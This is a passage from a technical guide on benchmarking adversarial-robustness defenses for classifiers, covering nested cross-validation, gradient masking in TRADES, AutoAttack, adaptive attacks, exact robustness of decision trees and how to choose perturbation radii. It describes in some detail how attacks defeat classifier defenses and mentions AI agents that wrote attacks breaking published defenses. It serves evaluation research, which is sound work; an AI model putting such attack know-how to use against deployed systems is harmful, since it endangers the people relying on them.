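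In the dataset of 500, cross-validation uses all 400 non-test examples for validation and lowers the standard error from 4.9 points to about 2.4. The second figure is approximate because the models share much of their training data. The researcher then trains the winning configuration on all 400 examples. With five folds, each configuration must be trained five times instead of once. Results also depend on how the data are divided into folds. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 repeats of cross-validation as accepted practice. Schneider and colleagues found that five repeats of five-fold cross-validation gave 38% lower odds of being misled than a single validation set.

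The test part still has only 100 examples, so its standard error is still 4.9 points. Publishing the winner's cross-validation score instead of a test score would overstate its performance, because the winner was chosen for that score. Varma and Simon showed how large this bias can be by generating datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no difference between the two classes, so that every classifier's true error was 50%. When they tuned a support vector machine by cross-validation, the best setting's cross-validation error was below 30% in 38% of the datasets.

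Nested cross-validation solves this with two loops. The outer loop divides all the data into folds, and each fold serves once as the test set. In each round, the inner loop runs the whole selection on the remaining folds. The researcher then trains the selected configuration on those folds and attacks it on the outer fold. All 500 examples contribute to the test result, which brings its standard error to about 2.2 points. Varma and Simon found the resulting estimates almost unbiased, and *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found the same at every sample size it simulated. Different rounds may select different configurations, so the result measures the defense together with its selection procedure, as a comparison of defenses should.

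The extra work of nested cross-validation matters more for comparing methods than for using them. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with the shortcut of reusing the selection score, using 12 classification algorithms on 115 datasets. The two approaches picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, and when they didn't, their picks usually performed similarly on new data. Wainer and Cawley concluded that someone who only needs a good classifier can take the shortcut, provided the algorithms have few hyperparameters.

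Wainer and Cawley did not extend this advice to researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another, because the shortcut changed the ranking. Under nested cross-validation, random forests came first with an average rank of 3.4, and gradient boosting came third with 4.0. The shortcut swapped their positions, with average ranks of 3.0 for gradient boosting and 4.0 for random forests. Wainer and Cawley think gradient boosting had more room to overfit because it had one more hyperparameter to tune.

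### Robust accuracy, clean accuracy or both

The pseudocode selects hyperparameters on robust accuracy alone, which still partly accounts for clean accuracy. An attacker can leave an input unchanged, so an example counts as robust only if the model also classifies the unaltered version correctly. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

This criterion can still select a useless model. If 70% of a dataset belongs to one class, a model that always predicts that class has a robust accuracy of 70% at every radius. The criterion would select it over a classifier with a clean accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 65%. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) suspected that some of their fraud-detection models had drifted toward predicting the majority class, even though the models were tuned for clean and robust accuracy together.

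A second option is a weighted mixture. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, minimized the average of clean and adversarial error. If *C* is clean accuracy, *R* is robust accuracy and λ is the weight on *C*, the mixture is

$$\lambda C + (1-\lambda) R = R + \lambda\,(C - R).$$

At λ = 0.5, an example that the model gets right only without an attack counts half as much as one it also gets right under attack. The right weight depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, which we can't learn from the validation data.

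A third option is to maximize robust accuracy while requiring a minimum clean accuracy. Duesterwald and colleagues limited how far clean accuracy could fall below that of an undefended model. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the undefended model had 99.3% clean and 0.4% robust accuracy. With no limit, their grid search selected a configuration with 70.9% clean and 40.0% robust accuracy. With a limit of 14 points, it selected one with 85.6% clean and 38.3% robust accuracy. The limit thus raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.7 points. A mixture with λ above about 0.10 would also score the second configuration higher than the first.

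In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) accepted a configuration if it kept at least 90% of the undefended model's clean accuracy and improved accuracy under attack.

A floor on ordinary accuracy is easier to justify than a weight, because users often know how much ordinary accuracy they can lose. But validation noise can put a configuration on the wrong side of the floor, and a strict floor may exclude every configuration. Duesterwald and colleagues found that random searches sometimes produced no configuration that met the floor, so the selection rules need a fallback. Their formula also defines the floor in terms of test accuracy, but for a fair comparison researchers have to check it on validation data.

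Researchers can also avoid choosing a weight by keeping every configuration that no other beats on both measures, a set known as the Pareto frontier. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) uses one for robustness against two kinds of attack. A frontier doesn't give a single number to rank, and it is open to the same leakage as a single score. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that frontiers tuned on CIFAR-10 test data almost always beat those tuned on validation data, and concluded that earlier results were substantially inflated.

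If the table ranks defenses by robust accuracy, the simplest approach is to select hyperparameters by robust accuracy too and report clean accuracy beside it. If the intended use requires a minimum clean accuracy, the same minimum should apply to every defense.

### The training radius as a hyperparameter

The hyperparameter search should include the training radius. Researchers commonly train a defense at the radius they will test it at, but the best training radius for a given threat can be larger or smaller.

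An early example comes from regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, compared their own defense with gradient regularization, which penalizes a model if its loss changes steeply with the input. For a small ℓ∞ radius ε, the worst loss an attacker can cause is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1.$$

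Gradient regularization minimizes the right-hand side, with a strength σ in place of ε. In the standard derivation, σ equals the attack radius, so it acts as a training radius.

Nguyen and Raff used an attack radius of 0.1. To make the baseline as strong as possible, they sampled values of its σ from 0.01 to 16 instead of fixing it at 0.1, and chose among them by cross-validation. On a dataset of malware risk scores, the chosen value was 2.9, 29 times the attack radius. The baseline beat their defense on this dataset, with a mean squared error under PGD of 0.157 against 0.251. The error without any defense was 0.322. Their defense won on the other five prediction tasks, and those wins are more convincing because they tuned the baseline's σ over a wide range.

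Duesterwald and colleagues found smaller gaps in image classification. They tuned the training radius and the share of adversarial examples in each training batch on 12,000 validation images. Grid search selected a training radius of 0.49 for a test radius of 0.3 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 0.049 for a test radius of 0.03 on SVHN. When they added minimums for clean accuracy, the selected radii fell to 0.22 and 0.032. The best training radius therefore also depends on the selection criterion.

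A larger training radius can help because robustness on training examples only partly carries over to new ones. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) gives overfitting as the reason for training on MNIST at a radius of 0.2 to withstand changes of 0.1, and at 0.4 to withstand 0.3. But a network with limited capacity may fail to learn anything useful against a strong attacker. Duesterwald and colleagues saw robustness on MNIST drop sharply at training radii of 0.3 and above when they trained only on adversarial examples.

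No single ratio of training radius to test radius suits every defense. On CIFAR-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found only marginal gains from training at 1.1 or 1.2 times the test radius of 8/255. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) adjusts the radius for each training example, and the average settled near 11/255, above the usual 8/255. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) compared training radii of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 and found that larger ones gave better robustness at a test radius of 8/255. But in *Make Some Noise* (2022), raising the training radius from 8/255 to 12/255 cut the robust accuracy of one method that trains with a single attack step from 46% to zero.

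*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that, in the mathematical model it studies, the training radius that maximizes robust accuracy generally differs from the test radius, and the difference depends on the norm in a complicated way. A search over training radii should therefore include the test radius and values on both sides of it.

### What the selection costs

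The number of models to train depends heavily on how researchers specify the training radii. Consider a comparison with 12 datasets, 9 threats, 5 defenses and 30 configurations per defense. If the radii are absolute values, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, training does not depend on the threat, so researchers can train 12 × 5 × 30 = 1,800 models and test each against all nine threats. If the radii are multiples of the test radius, or if each model is trained against the attack used to test it, every threat needs its own models, and the total rises to 1,800 × 9 = 16,200.

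| Validation method | Trainings if all threats share models | Trainings if each threat needs its own |
|---|---|---|
| One validation set | 1,800 | 16,200 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| Nested cross-validation, five folds in each loop | 45,000 | 405,000 |

These counts leave out refits and repeated seeds. Since only small datasets need the last two methods, a real comparison would mix the rows.

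Sharing models makes the grid coarser for each threat, because the same thirty configurations must include suitable training radii for all nine. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods that aim for provable robustness, instead tries training radii of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test radius in one of its CIFAR-10 settings.

With one validation set, both approaches need 16,200 validation attacks and 540 test results, one for each defense in each of the 108 cells. For neural networks, attacks usually take far less compute than training. Suppose a network trains for 50 epochs on 50,000 images with ten-step PGD. Each image needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the weight update in every epoch, so training needs 27.5 million. A ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images needs 10,000, so nine such attacks add about 0.3%. Training once and attacking nine times therefore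 takes just over a ninth of the compute needed to train nine times. Even if each attack needed a hundred times as many gradient computations, all nine would add only about a third to the compute for training.

For decision trees, however, evaluation can take longer than training. Gerlach and colleagues used an exact solver to check whether any allowed change could fool a model. For their most efficient robust forests, this check took 10 to 100 times as long as training, so reusing trained models across threats saves little time.

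Minimum-norm attacks, which *Adversarial Frontiers* uses, can also reduce the number of runs. Such an attack searches for the smallest change to each example that makes the model err. The robust accuracy at any radius is then the share of examples for which this change is larger than the radius, so one run covers every radius. If the nine threats are three minimum-norm attacks at three radii each, each model needs three runs instead of nine, which reduces the total from 16,200 validation runs to 5,400.

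Training still takes a lot of compute. Mendes and colleagues used about 50,000 GPU hours to train 19,208 configurations across three image datasets, an average of 2.6 GPU hours each, which includes many shortened runs. At that rate, 1,800 trainings take about 4,700 GPU hours, and 16,200 take about 42,000.

They also tested whether they could identify promising configurations by training with a weaker attack. On ImageNet, errors after training with one attack step correlated above 0.95 with errors after training with twenty, and the median training time fell by 54%. On SVHN, at the larger of two radii, the correlation was as low as 0.53. Training with a weaker attack can thus shorten the list of candidates, but the remaining ones still need full training and a validation attack before one is chosen to represent the defense.

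## Which attacks should be used for selection and for the final test?

Screening with a weaker attack saves compute, but the attack misses some adversarial examples, so its errors always make models look more robust than they are. These errors are larger for some configurations than for others, so they can bias the selection, and more validation data do not reduce them. Sampling noise from a small validation set, by contrast, favors no configuration on average and shrinks as the set grows.

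Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this error a model's obscurity to the attack. Suppose configuration *c* has true robust accuracy *R*_c, and the attack misses existing adversarial examples for a further share *G*_c of the data. Apart from noise, the measured accuracy is *R*_c + *G*_c. A search picks the highest sum, so it prefers configuration Y to a better configuration X whenever

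$$G_Y - G_X > R_X - R_Y.$$

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) report such a pair in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied β, the weight TRADES puts on robustness. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Configuration | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference |
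|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 24.0 |
| β = 3 | 28.5% | 22.9% | 5.6 |

Selection with PGD favors β = 1 by 0.3 points, although it is 18 points behind under AutoAttack. A larger validation set would only make the same wrong choice more certain, and a confidence interval around an average rank would not reveal the error. If the search had also included β = 6, selection with PGD would have chosen it, and it was also the best configuration under AutoAttack (29.4% under PGD and 24.4% under AutoAttack).

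This problem is more likely in wider searches. If each configuration has an independent 10% chance of defeating the validation attack without being robust, a search over five configurations has a 41% chance of including at least one such configuration, and a search over thirty has a 96% chance.

### Gradient masking

The β = 1 networks show signs of gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The simplest cause is overconfidence. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient that PGD follows is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class, so it nearly vanishes when *p* is close to 1.

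If the correct logit leads by 5, then 1 − *p* is about 0.007. PGD still works in the ℓ∞ norm, because each step uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change any prediction, but it raises the lead to 500 and lowers 1 − *p* to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed gradient is zero and gives PGD no step direction.

A loss surface can also be so jagged that the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. In both cases, a warning sign is that an attack without gradients beats one with gradients, since the gradient-free attack has less information. Uesato and colleagues used an attack that estimates slopes by comparing the model's outputs at pairs of nearby inputs. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense that had scored 75% on CIFAR-10, to below 10%.

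Li and colleagues used the same sign to test how often TRADES masks gradients. For each setting in the table below, they trained ten networks that differed only in random seed, and kept each network's checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. They counted a network as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Each entry is the number of masked networks out of ten.

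| β | Batch 128, learning rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These fifteen settings would make an ordinary hyperparameter grid, and in eight of them most networks had masked gradients. Small batches, high learning rates and low β all made masking more common. With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, one network scored 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while another that differed only in its seed scored 28.7% and 10.4%. Picking the seed with the higher PGD accuracy would have roughly halved the accuracy under AutoAttack.

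The problem was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where one of six networks had masked gradients at β = 1 and none did at higher values. All the experiments used one type of network, and the 8-point threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the results are enough to show that TRADES cannot be assumed safe at every setting. Talluri (2026) cites them to make this point in *AUTO-ART*, which combines a literature survey with a testing toolkit.

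Li and colleagues attribute the masking to how TRADES trains the network. Its internal attack alters images to make the network's outputs differ from those for the originals, while training pulls the two outputs together. The network can learn to satisfy the training objective by making the attack fail.

They detect the problem with a measure called the first-order stationary condition. If *g* is the gradient at the point *x*ᵏ where an ℓ∞ attack on *x*⁰ ended, the measure is

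$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^{k}-x^{0},\, g\rangle.$$

The first term is the largest increase in loss that this gradient predicts within the radius, and the second is the part that the attack's change already accounts for. A value near zero means that the attack has converged, while a large value suggests masking. When the value passed a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and they never selected a checkpoint above the threshold. For the seeds that had produced masked networks, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%. The check adds little computation because the validation attack already computes the gradients.

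### AutoAttack and its supplements

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. An example counts as robust only if all four of these attacks fail on it:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the cross-entropy loss.
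- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses only the model's outputs.

The loss in APGD-DLR is a response to the overconfidence problem. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}}-z_{\text{third}}}.$$

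The numerator is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the loss stays the same.

Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below for eight of those 13. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 8/255, for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues and four later defenses from groups led by Atzmon, Chan, Xiao and Pang.

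| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Chan | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Pang | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

Under APGD-CE alone, Pang's model would rank first, with twice the accuracy of Mądry's, but AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of Pang's model to zero. Each of the four attacks badly overstates the robustness of at least one model. APGD-DLR fails least badly, with accuracy on Xiao's model about 12 points higher than under Square Attack.

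AutoAttack is still the basis of the RobustBench leaderboard, but by late 2026 researchers had supplemented it in several ways. *Adversarial Frontiers* builds ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for a fixed budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its algorithm starts with an empty set. At each step, it adds a new attack or gives more passes to one already in the set, choosing the option that most reduces the gap to the best result of the whole pool per added pass.

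The researchers built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. Over the whole curve of robustness against radius, the largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. But at the usual ℓ∞ radii, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points on average. The pool also has no gradient-free attack, so these ensembles can overestimate the robustness of defenses that mask gradients. A researcher who uses them to select among many configurations should add a gradient-free attack.

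Some attacks change only a few pixels but can change them completely. The usual test for these attacks combines two gradient-based runs with a random search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) replaces this combination with a single search that uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels but keeps a change only if the measured loss improves. In the paper's experiments, this search was stronger than the combined test, or within one point of it, in 17 of 18 settings, using less than half of the combined test's maximum compute.

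Two models in the same experiments were trained against one of the gradient-based attacks. Their accuracies were 75% and 81% under the more effective gradient-based run, but 35% and 61% under random search. Validating a defense only with the attack used to train it is therefore especially risky.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) proposes a different supplement, which is to plant a few mislabeled examples in the training data and measure how easily an attack restores their true labels.

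### Attacks designed for one defense

AutoAttack aims only at misclassification, and some defenses need to be tested with attacks that have a different goal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defense. Almost all thirteen had already passed adaptive tests in the papers that proposed them.

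One of the defenses rejected an image if its logits moved unusually when the defense added noise. Standard attacks produced images either more or less sensitive to noise than real ones. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an unaltered image from another class. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and averaging over the noise cut it to zero.

Another defense kept only the largest activations in each layer, which made the outputs jump after tiny changes to the input. The researchers attacked it with a smoothed gradient estimated from 20,000 such changes, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses.

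More recent defenses have failed in similar ways. One is diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classification. Talluri cites 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues in which the defense's apparent robustness collapsed once attackers computed gradients correctly through the whole system and sampled its randomness properly.

Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare defenses on equal terms. Suppose defense A scores 50% under AutoAttack and defense B scores 48%. A specialist then spends a month designing an attack that lowers A's accuracy to 44%, while nobody studies B. Both 44% and 48% are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the difference may only reflect the extra effort spent attacking A. Ignoring the new attack would be worse, since A's robust accuracy is now known to be at most 44%.

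A reasonable compromise is to run a common set of attacks on every defense, give each defense a similar budget for an adaptive attack, and try each adaptive attack on every other defense it can run on. An example counts as robust only if no attack succeeds on it. Reporting the results from the common attacks separately lets readers see whether the adaptive attacks changed the ranking of the defenses.

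This matters less when all the defenses are forms of adversarial training. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that dozens of these train differently but should be attacked the same way. Defenses that detect attacks, add randomness or clean the input need more individual attention.

Automation could make it practical to attack every defense with equal effort. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code of 51 real defense implementations and asked them to write attacks. The best agent on these implementations broke 21% of them. Another broke 13% of them but 75% of a set of simplified teaching versions. These agents used models from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. If agents can now break defenses reliably, a benchmark could use the same agent and compute budget against each defense.

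### Exact results for decision trees

With a single decision tree, a program can calculate robust accuracy exactly. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, with a lower limit *l*ⱼ and an upper limit *u*ⱼ for every feature *j*. The smallest ℓ∞ change that moves an input *x* into the box is

$$d(x,\text{leaf}) = \max_j\ \max(l_j-x_j,\ x_j-u_j,\ 0).$$

Suppose *x* = (0.45, 0.30) and a leaf with the wrong class covers all inputs whose first feature is above 0.5 and second is above 0.6. The input must move by 0.05 in the first feature and 0.30 in the second, so the distance is 0.30 and an attacker with a radius of 0.1 cannot reach the leaf. If the attacker cannot reach any leaf with a wrong class and the tree classifies *x* correctly, the example is robust at that radius. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and 20 features, this takes at most 20,000 feature checks per example, and the smallest distance to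 a wrong-class leaf determines whether the example is robust at every other radius too.

A forest is harder because its prediction depends on one leaf from each tree, and the number of possible leaf combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. That is why Gerlach and colleagues' exact solver took so much longer than training.

Calculating a tree's robust accuracy exactly removes the bias of a weak attack, leaving only sampling noise. Gradient attacks would be useless here because a tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Under PGD, the tree's measured robust accuracy would equal its clean accuracy. In a table that includes both trees and neural networks, a tree with an exact robust accuracy of 60% may be more robust than a network that scores 62% under attack, because the attack may have missed some adversarial examples.

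### The attack's own settings

Attacks also have hyperparameters, such as the number of steps, the step size and the loss, and these can matter as much as the choice of defense. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a setting controls how closely the search follows the gradient when it picks new pixels. Changing it from 4 to 1 raised one ImageNet model's measured accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0%, because at 1 the search kept returning to the same few pixels.

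Researchers should choose these settings on examples outside the test set, though for a slightly different reason than with defenses. Tuning an attack on test images can make it look stronger than it would be on new images, and can distort a comparison if the researcher tunes harder against one defense than against another. It cannot push measured accuracy below the model's true accuracy on those images, because an adversarial example is real however the attacker found it.

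*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* checks whether an attack's settings were overfitted to the images used to choose them. It compared nine variants of three settings and the pixel-choice setting on 500 ImageNet images, using two models, and kept the strongest. This variant lowered the two models' accuracy by 3.2 and 1.8 points more than an earlier version of the attack on those images, and by 2.3 and 2.8 points more on 1,000 separate images. The average gain was about 2.5 points on both sets, so there is no sign of overfitting to the first 500 images.

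On three models not used for tuning, the gains were smaller, from 0.9 to 1.6 points, and the smallest was not statistically significant. The attack may have become somewhat specialized to the two models it was tuned on. A benchmark should therefore tune its common attacks on validation examples from several defenses, or use attacks with fixed settings such as AutoAttack.

### Dividing the work

Running a strong attack on every configuration takes a lot of compute. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, AutoAttack needed about 6,000 forward and backward passes per image on CIFAR-10 models with robust accuracy near 60%, compared with 20 for ten-step PGD. Nine AutoAttack runs on 1,000 validation images take 54 million passes, about as many as the 50-epoch training run in the earlier example. Using AutoAttack on every configuration would therefore roughly double the total.

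Researchers can avoid most of this by screening with an attack that needs less computation. The screening attack should combine a short gradient-based search, preferably with a loss like DLR, and a short gradient-free search. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced AutoAttack without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The paper argues that this doesn't affect comparisons between its models because they were all tested with the same attack. That is plausible for those models, but the argument would fail for a configuration whose gradient masking stops the reduced attack but not the full one.

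Keeping a fixed number of top configurations after screening is risky, because masked configurations could take every place. *Adversarial Frontiers* points to a safer rule. A stronger attack can only lower a score, so a configuration cannot win if its score under the screening attack is below another's score under the strong attack. In a whole search, this means running the strong attack on configurations from highest to lowest screening score, and stopping when the next screening score is below the best strong-attack score so far.

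| Configuration | Screening score | Strong score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 31% |
| B | 55% | 49% |
| C | 52% | 48% |
| D | 47% | not needed |
| 26 others | below 47% | not needed |

Configuration A led the screening because it masks gradients, and its score drops under the strong attack. B then scores 49% under the strong attack. C could still have beaten that score, but D could not, so running the strong attack on only A, B and C gives the same winner as running it thirty times. If this ratio held for all nine threats, the strong attacks would add about 10% to the training compute instead of doubling it.

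The guarantee holds only if both attacks use the same validation examples and the strong attack's score also counts as broken every example that the fast attack broke. Defenses with random components need repeated runs, because the model may misclassify the same altered image in one run but not the next. The rule saves little computation when many configurations mask gradients, since each may need a strong attack before the search can stop.

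Choosing when to stop training requires a validation attack about every epoch, so that attack usually has to use little compute. The stationarity check of Li and colleagues is useful for this step, and a researcher can run the strong attack on the few best checkpoints. The researcher then evaluates the selected model on the test data, using the strong attack and any adaptive attack already developed on validation examples.

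## How large should the perturbation radius be on each dataset?

Even a strong attack cannot show which of two defenses is better if the radius is badly chosen. If the radius is too small, the attacker can change almost no predictions, and every defense scores close to its clean accuracy. If it is too large, no model can do better than always predicting the most common class. In both cases the defenses are nearly tied, so their order is mostly noise.

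Using one radius for every dataset can cause both problems. The time-series study *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* used an archive of 128 datasets and limited every change to ±0.1 per time step. Under PGD, an undefended network's average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 43.7%. This average doesn't show whether the radius suits each dataset, because the network would also average 43.7% if it scored 0% on half of them and 87.4% on the rest. The series also differ in length, and the same limit tends to allow more damage on longer ones because small changes add up across time steps.

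Vos and Verwer found both problems at the same ℓ∞ radius, 0.1, in two-class tabular data with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. On the cylinder-bands dataset, the best achievable accuracy at this radius is the same as without an attacker. On the blood-transfusion dataset, no classifier can beat always predicting the majority class.

Testing several radii does not help if they are all too large. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) attacked medical-imaging models at radii from 2/255 to 32/255. Attacks with full access to the convolutional networks succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time across that range. A comparison of defenses for such models might need to start below 2/255.

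### A bound from overlapping examples

Vos and Verwer calculate how well any classifier could do at a given radius, without training one. With two classes, the steps are:

1. Around each example, mark the region the attacker can move it to.
2. Join two examples if they belong to different classes and their regions overlap. In the ℓ∞ norm this happens when no feature differs by more than 2ε, because the attacker can then move both examples to the midpoint.
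3. Find the largest set of joined pairs in which no example appears twice. This is a maximum matching.
4. Subtract the number of pairs from the number of examples.

A classifier gives only one answer at the point that a pair shares, so the attacker can make it wrong on at least one of the two examples. No example belongs to two pairs, so these losses add up. If *M*_ε is the matching at radius ε and there are *n* examples, every classifier *f* satisfies

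$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f) \le \frac{n-|M_\varepsilon|}{n}.$$

Take six examples with a single feature:

| Example | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a radius of 0.04, the regions around two examples overlap only if the examples are within 0.08 of each other. No two examples from different classes are that close, so the bound is 6/6. At 0.06 the limit is 0.12, which joins B to D, C to D, and C to E. The largest matching has two pairs, B–D and C–E, so no classifier can get more than four examples right. A classifier that splits at 0.5 gets four right, all except C and D. At 0.18 the matching has three pairs (A–D, B–E and C–F), and the bound drops to 3/6, which a constant prediction achieves.

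The bound is exact for the given examples. By König's theorem, the number of pairs in the maximum matching equals the smallest number of examples whose removal eliminates every overlap between the classes. Some classifier gets all the remaining examples right, but it may have to memorize them, so a trained model can do much worse on new data. Vos and Verwer found that trees with only one or two levels of splits sometimes reached the bound on training data.

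With more than two classes, a matching still gives a valid limit on accuracy, but it can be loose. If the regions of three examples from three different classes all overlap, a matching can pair only two of the examples, so it gives a limit of 2/3, but a classifier can get only one of the three right. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (2023) finds the exact optimum with a linear program, which can become too large to solve. It also gives upper and lower bounds that are faster to compute and nearly meet at the radii researchers use. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) uses the two-class graph to bound a model's loss instead of its accuracy.

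### Three radii per dataset

As the radius grows, the bound falls from its value without an attacker, usually 100%, to the share of the majority class. Vos and Verwer choose the three radii at which it stands at 25%, 50% and 75% of that range. If the majority class makes up a share *q* of the examples and the bound starts at 100%, the targets are

$$q + k\,(1-q), \qquad k = 0.75,\ 0.50,\ 0.25.$$

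If the majority class makes up 60% of a dataset, the three radii are where the bound equals 90%, 80% and 70%. The bound never rises as the radius grows, so a program can find these radii by binary search. Vos and Verwer applied the rule to eight datasets and ranked their methods across the resulting 24 combinations of dataset and radius.

The rule does not depend on any model, so it cannot favor one type of defense through the choice of a reference model. However, the bound depends on the sample size. In a larger sample, the nearest example of the other class tends to be closer, so the bound reaches each target at a smaller radius. The bound is also optimistic, so trained models may all fall to the majority-class level at radii well below the largest of the three.

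For images, the bound is often no help. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between examples of different classes in several datasets. In 10,000 CIFAR-10 images it was 0.27, so the regions around examples of different classes don't overlap until the radius reaches half of that, about 34/255. At the usual radius of 8/255, the bound is still 100%, far above what real defenses achieve. The measurements do show that datasets differ widely, since overlap starts at 0.44 for the handwritten digits of MNIST but at 0.035 for a set of German traffic signs.

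### The radius at which an undefended model starts to fail

Gerlach and colleagues let a trained model set the radius. They look for the radius at which an undefended random forest loses about 10% of its accuracy. The loss is relative to clean accuracy:

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A forest with 90% clean accuracy would therefore have 81% robust accuracy at the chosen radius. They use an undefended forest because training a defended one would already require a radius. They keep the target low because larger changes are easier to detect.

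The search starts with a guess at the radius. An exact solver checks which test examples an attacker could change successfully within that radius. The program then calculates η and uses the slope of the curve to make a better guess. If this takes too many steps, the program interpolates between the best guesses on either side of the target. It also stores the smallest successful change found for each example, so later rounds can skip examples known to fail. The search stops when η is close enough to 10% or when two successive radii are almost identical.

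The table gives the radii for the six datasets. The other columns come from the later comparison of defenses, for which Gerlach and colleagues trained new forests and tuned them jointly for clean and robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Examples used | Radius | Undefended forest, clean | Same, under attack | Relative loss | Best method under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | 0.05 | 97% | 86% | 11% | 88% |
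| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.04 | 92% | 83% | 10% | 92% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.06 | 73% | 70% | 4% | 72% |
| Adult (census data) | 10,000 | 0.0033 | 85% | 84% | 1% | 85% |
| Microsoft malware | 10,000 | 0.007 | 58% | 41% | 29% | 60% |
| Payment fraud | 10,000 | 0.00015 | 77% | 10% | 87% | 78% |

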